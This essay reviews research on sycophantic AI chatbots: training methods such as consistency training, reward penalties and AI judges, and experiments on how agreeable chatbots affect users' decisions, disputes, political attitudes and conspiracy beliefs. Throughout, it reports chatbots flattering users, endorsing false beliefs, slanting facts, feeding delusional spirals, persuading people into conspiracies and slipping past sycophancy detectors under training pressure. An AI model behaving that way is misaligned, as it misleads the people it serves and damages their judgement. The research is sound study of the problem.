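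*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses pairs of questions that differ only in whether the user suggests a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The chatbot is trained to give the same answer with the suggestion as it gave without it. Because the target is the chatbot's own answer, this method can't correct mistakes the chatbot makes without the suggestion. The target answers also have to come from the current model, since answers from an older one can teach the chatbot outdated habits and make it less capable. If developers applied the method too broadly, a chatbot might learn to ignore users who have good evidence.

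### A penalty for agreement

A developer can also leave the data alone and subtract something from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the version that Shapira and colleagues derive, the corrected reward for a request that contains a false belief is

r(x, y) − λA(x, y)

and the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing endorsement is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

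Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If corrections already do better, λ is zero and nothing changes. In the worked example, m₁ is 1.5^β and m₀ is 1, so λ is 0.41, which equals the advantage the raters gave to endorsement.

This penalty lowers endorsement from about 76 per cent only to the base model's rate of 30 per cent. Shapira and colleagues chose that target to change the chatbot as little as possible, and they prove that no other solution stays closer to what ordinary training would have produced. They did not train a model with the penalty.

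Papadatos and Freedman tested a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple detector, to recognize sycophancy from the reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. Then they asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, telling it in some cases that the user liked the poem and in others that the user disliked it, and used the reward to pick the best of up to 32 answers. As the number of answers increased, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion with the ordinary reward and less with the penalty.

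The penalty works only to the extent that the detector catches agreement with false beliefs. An answer can support a false belief without stating it, for example by listing only the facts that favor it, and strong training pressure may push the chatbot toward whatever forms of agreement the detector misses. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would punish the chatbot for agreeing with users who are right.

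The penalty also has no effect on self-agreement when the user states no view. If someone just asks whether the vaccine is safe, there is no stated belief to endorse, so A is zero for every answer, and the penalty doesn't reduce the reward that Nora and like-minded raters gave to the story about hidden deaths.

### Rules and AI judges

The remaining option is to stop relying on raters' approval and have an AI model score answers against written rules. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this, because the bias they describe begins with people's preferences.

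However, rules can contain the same bias. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, rules that favoured values such as supportiveness and rules that favoured their opposites led to different levels of sycophancy, and the gap grew with training. It was 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps, so a developer who checked early would have seen almost nothing, but it reached 1.07 after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The rules stayed the same, so this growth is what we would expect if longer training works like a higher β.

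Training a model to have a pleasant manner can also make it agree more, even without any rule about agreement. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that five AI models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs after researchers retrained them to sound warmer.

Mytsyk and colleagues cite a study in which turning the user's assertion into a neutral question reduced sycophancy more than instructing the chatbot not to be sycophantic. But this also hides the user's belief from the chatbot, so if the belief is mistaken, the chatbot can't explain why.

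An AI judge also has beliefs, which it learned largely from what people have written. In the worked example, disagreement among human raters limits the reward gap to 0.41 when half of them share a false belief. Using a single AI judge that holds the belief resembles the last row of the earlier table, where every rater shares it. Replacing Nora with the judge removes her error if the judge is right about the vaccine, but if it has learned a popular mistake, no rater is left to vote against that mistake.

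## What agreeable AI answers do to the people who ask

Suppose a chatbot has learned from human raters or an AI judge to agree too readily. Nora tells it she is inclined to refuse the vaccine because she doesn't trust the hospital. It replies that her caution makes sense and gives her four reasons for it.

The selection claim predicts that she will like this chatbot and come back to it. The justification claim predicts that she will leave with more reasons for a decision she had already made, and that those reasons will suit her better than anything on the hospital page. The expression claim predicts less here because nobody else sees the conversation, though she may post the answer afterwards. The small-effect claim predicts that she will pick up few new false beliefs and do what she would have done anyway.

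Unlike the writers and broadcasters in Williams's market, who need many customers with the same wish, a chatbot can write excuses for a single man who wants to believe he doesn't drink too much. It can also answer his wife's objections as she raises them.

### Thirty decisions

In the broadest test so far, agreeable chatbots did not push people further in the direction they already leaned, contrary to a common fear. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30, including how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest money and how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions straight away and others after discussing the problem with a chatbot for about three minutes.

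The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning, and 62 per cent of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. Yet the conversation brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without the chatbot, their final choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to it reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts.

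The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. In one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, the gap widened, and the change was marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

Sycophancy still cancelled the benefit of the advice, but it did not drive people further apart. A second version of the chatbot, instructed to help users feel confident in their leaning, was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument on the user's side. With this version, the gap between the two groups was about the same as with no chatbot.

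Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people useful information, and that people who are used to chatbots allow for the slant. An invented example shows how this could work. Two people guess that a tax bill is $5,000 and $9,000. The chatbot's honest estimate is $7,000, but it shades this towards whatever each person has said. Each person adds back the shading they expect, then settles halfway between their own guess and the corrected advice:

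| Shading towards the user | Shading the user expects | Final answers | Gap (at first $4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $6,000 and $8,000 | $2,000 |
| $800 | $800 | $6,000 and $8,000 | $2,000 |
| $800 | None | $5,600 and $8,400 | $2,800 |
| $1,600 | $800 | $5,600 and $8,400 | $2,800 |
| $2,400 | None | $4,800 and $9,200 | $4,400 |

Users who correctly anticipate how much the AI slants its advice lose nothing by it. But the third row shows that even a completely trusting user can move towards the middle, as long as the slanted advice still lies between the two starting guesses. The narrower gap therefore doesn't prove that people allowed for the slant. People who use AI at least weekly converged more than people who use it less often, which is better evidence that people allowed for it, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

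Two results directly support the information explanation. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. People's choices also converged more when the chatbot stated more facts.

It is harder to rule out that people simply benefited from a pause. Those who had no conversation had less time to reconsider, because they went straight from their leaning to their choice. Conlon and Schwardmann found no link between the length of a conversation and the amount of convergence, but every conversation lasted between two and a half and four minutes, a range too narrow to reveal much. A comparison group that spent three minutes thinking alone would show whether the pause explains the benefit.

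### Quarrels and apologies

The results look much worse when people ask about their own quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models approve of what a user has done. They report that the models did so "49% more often than humans".

That figure is easy to misunderstand. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as 49 per cent more likely than a human to affirm your view. On general requests for advice, humans approved 39 per cent of the time, while the models in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint approved between 77 and 94 per cent of the time, with an average of 87. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did, a difference of 48 percentage *points*. A 49 per cent increase would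 have brought them only to about 58 per cent. The 49 seems to be the average of the 48-point difference and two other figures. The models approved in 51 per cent of disputes where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and in 47 per cent of cases that described harmful actions.

The rates for general requests and for harmful actions leave out most of the answers, which were neutral or only implied approval. If we count every answer to the general requests, the preprint's figures show explicit approval in about 25 per cent of the AI answers and 12 per cent of the human ones, so the models still approved explicitly about twice as often.

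Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effect on users. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read one AI-written reply. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. On seven-point scales, the people who met with approval differed from the people who met with disapproval as follows:

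| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, in a warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, labelled as from an AI or a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People who received approving replies were also less likely to apologize or admit fault when they wrote to the other person (50% versus 75%). Those told an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

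All these differences are between people who got approving replies and people who got disapproving ones. Suppose someone who consulted nobody would score 5 on willingness to make amends. The difference is half a point if disapproval raises this to 5.5 and approval leaves it at 5, but also if disapproval leaves it at 5 and approval lowers it to 4.5. The flattering chatbot has done harm only in the second case. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

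Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot. In an experiment with 1,099 people, talking once to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more, or make them less likely to consider that person's point of view, than talking to the neutral one did. This suggests that much of the difference in the earlier experiments came from the chatbot that criticized people, although blame is not the same as willingness to apologize.

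That would still matter in practice. If the chatbot tells Nora that she did nothing wrong, when an honest friend would have told her that she was rude to her sister, she loses the chance to put it right. But the chatbot would have failed to correct her, which is different from making her worse.

### Political views and three weeks of advice

Political attitudes are closer to the subject of most misinformation research. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with chatbots designed to be sycophantic made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Ordinary chatbots had no effect, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's account of the experiments.

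Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts from those of its validation. The one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while people's enjoyment came from the validation, PsyPost reports. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A chatbot could therefore be warm towards Nora without strengthening her views if it gave her the facts on both sides. A cold chatbot that listed only reported side effects could do more harm.

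People normally consult a chatbot more than once. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 Americans, most of whom held 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. The researchers chose topics where approval could do damage, such as a plan to end a friendship or a habit of neglecting sleep.

After three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood than users of the neutral one, and more of them intended to act on the chatbot's advice. They were almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family, and this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among users of the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with them. They were no more certain of their own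 views than users of the neutral chatbot, and no less intellectually humble.

These effects are small, and the last came from an exploratory measure. If they persist, they could affect beliefs in a way the experiment didn't measure. Nora's sister is the person most likely to tell her that the hospital story is false. If a chatbot makes talking to her sister feel like hard work, it could help keep Nora believing the story even if it never mentions the hospital.

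### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because they asked different questions:

| Experiment | Topic | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | Mostly economic decisions | Choices | No chatbot | Opposite sides move closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic | The same | Choices | No chatbot | No clear change |
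| Cheng and colleagues | Personal disputes | Feeling in the right, making amends | Disapproving chatbot | More self-righteous, less willing |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | Personal disputes | Blame, perspective-taking | Neutral chatbot | No clear change |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Personal problems | Certainty | Neutral chatbot | No clear change |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Personal problems | Satisfaction with other people | Neutral chatbot | Slightly lower |

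The measured effects of a flattering chatbot depend a good deal on the comparison group. Researchers find large differences when they compare it with a hostile chatbot, but the effects on judgement are small, absent or even helpful when the comparison is a neutral chatbot or none at all.

The topic probably matters too, though the evidence is weaker. A chatbot can supply information the user lacks about a tax bill, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account, so it can offer little except a verdict. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between their moral tasks and the others, but in those tasks the chatbot could have all the facts of the situation. They suggest that sycophancy may be more harmful on matters tied to people's identity.

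A chatbot's agreement could also do more damage when it affects what evidence the user sees. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle about finding a hidden rule for numbers. People usually test examples that fit their guess and seldom look for one that would refute it. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Someone who sees only confirming examples can reason well and still never discover that their guess is wrong.

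Whether users allow for flattery depends partly on whether they notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people asked to rate chatbots' sycophancy scored the more sycophantic ones over two standard deviations higher. But many users miss it when nobody draws attention to it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and mostly failed to see the difference. One thought their own phrasing of the questions was the reason the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas.

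Another participant told the less sycophantic chatbot a mistaken theory about a machine-learning problem. The chatbot corrected the mistake, and the participant rated it as unreliable because it had disagreed. Readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model judge newspapers the same way, and people can do this without wanting to be flattered.

Users who know about sycophancy may still be misled by it. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled users who reason perfectly and suspect that the chatbot is flattering them, but don't know by how much. These users became convinced of something false far less often than naive users, but some still did. They were most at risk when the chatbot was only moderately sycophantic, because they quickly learned to distrust one that agreed with everything.

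This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's result, because an average can improve while a few people end up much worse off. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people to whom this seems to have happened. In 37.5 per cent of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. These cases are extreme, and chat logs can't show how the same people would have fared without a chatbot, but a three-minute conversation about a tax bill can't rule out such cases.

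### Moving people against their priors

The chatbots discussed so far mostly agreed with the user. Others have been assigned to talk users out of false beliefs, and their success is a serious problem for the view that such beliefs merely reflect attitudes.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction persisted two months later. Belief also fell among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

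This comes close to the test the rationalization debate needs, which is to take away people's reasons and see whether the belief survives. If substitute reasons were as plentiful as the strongest demand-side accounts suggest, the believers should have found new ones within two months and recovered their old confidence, but on average they didn't. One explanation is that the chatbot addressed each person's own reasons and could answer further ones as the person raised them, whereas most fact-checks address only a single claim.

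The result is easier to reconcile with milder versions of the view. Mercier has always held that people accept an unwelcome claim if it comes with a good argument. He thinks they seldom encounter one, but a chatbot can provide one by drawing on the literature on any conspiracy theory. Most of the belief also survived. After a 20 per cent reduction, someone who started out 80 per cent confident would still be 64 per cent confident.

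Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues had a chatbot argue either for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbot raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much less able to promote the theories. Because the participants had no firm belief beforehand, the chatbot was creating false beliefs, not just supplying reasons for old ones.

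Chatbots have shifted people's political views in trials. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. The models became more persuasive mainly by making more factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

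*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which chatbots were often better at swaying political opinions than professional debaters who had a financial incentive to win.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that chatbots with a political slant shifted the attitudes of its 336 participants, but that moderates seemed easier to convince. Some people with extreme views held stubbornly to them when the chatbot disagreed. This last finding is tentative because it comes from reading the conversations, and it fits poorly with the success of Costello's team among committed believers. The results may differ because the chatbots in this study appealed to political values, while the one Costello's team used appealed to evidence.

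Together, these experiments rule out the strongest demand-side view, that people's existing beliefs determine what they come to believe and content has no real influence. Existing beliefs make people harder to persuade, but a few minutes of well-chosen argument can move many of them, towards truth or falsehood. The small-effect claim may still describe ordinary media fairly well, since readers there seldom meet a patient opponent who can answer every objection, but it can't be true of people in every setting.

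However, the experiments don't test the selection claim, because researchers recruited the participants and paid them to stay for the whole argument. Nora might well change her mind about the hospital if she spent ten minutes with a chatbot that could draw on every inquiry into it, but she would have to start the conversation and continue past the first reply.

### Which chatbot people choose

People tend to prefer an approving chatbot to a disapproving one. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. Those who had discussed a real quarrel with the sycophantic chatbot were 13 per cent more willing to consult it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged their political beliefs.

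People who prefer approval to criticism might still like a balanced answer best. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then asked which they would most like to keep talking to. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

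A taste for confirmation explains this better than trust does. If people chose the agreeable chatbot because they thought it was right, we would expect them to have praised its advice. But the conversations lasted only three turns and were about personal problems, where someone may reasonably want sympathy. And nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two chatbots.

Conlon and Schwardmann got a different result when they made a chatbot even more agreeable. People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. Overall, about 65 per cent wanted the same one. The ordinary chatbot already took the user's side most of the time, so people may like some agreement without wanting more of it.

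Companies don't seem to be supplying more sycophancy either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more arguments for the user's side than against it. But about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy shows no upward trend among models released since 2024. The test covers economic decisions, so it can't show whether models have become more flattering about users' romantic relationships.

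Chatbot users may care more about avoiding hostile answers than about getting flattering ones, much as newsletter readers did with slanted news in the experiment by Chopra's team. If so, much of the preference for sycophancy in the experiments is a dislike of hostile answers, and a chatbot that disagreed politely and explained why might lose few users.

Users also differ widely in their opinions of agreeable answers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that some users complained its praise was worthless because it praised everything. Others welcomed the same behaviour and compared it to a therapist's support for a client. In about 9 per cent of the discussions, users voiced serious concerns, for example that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts.

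None of these choices separates a taste for agreement from honest error very well, since a user who shares the chatbot's mistake will think it gave the better answer. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered in 2026, could help. Participants rate AI answers to questions about maths, English usage and politics, and the researchers vary when they reveal the correct answers. If people still give high ratings to an agreeable answer they know is wrong, they can't be rewarding it for accuracy.

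People also choose a chatbot for many purposes at once, unlike a partisan website. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants wanted the chatbot's help most with complex problems and questions that had a correct answer, and less with moral ones. Nora may pick hers because it is good at tax forms and recipes, not for its views on hospitals. When she asks it about the vaccine, she will get the answer it gives everyone who asks the way she does.
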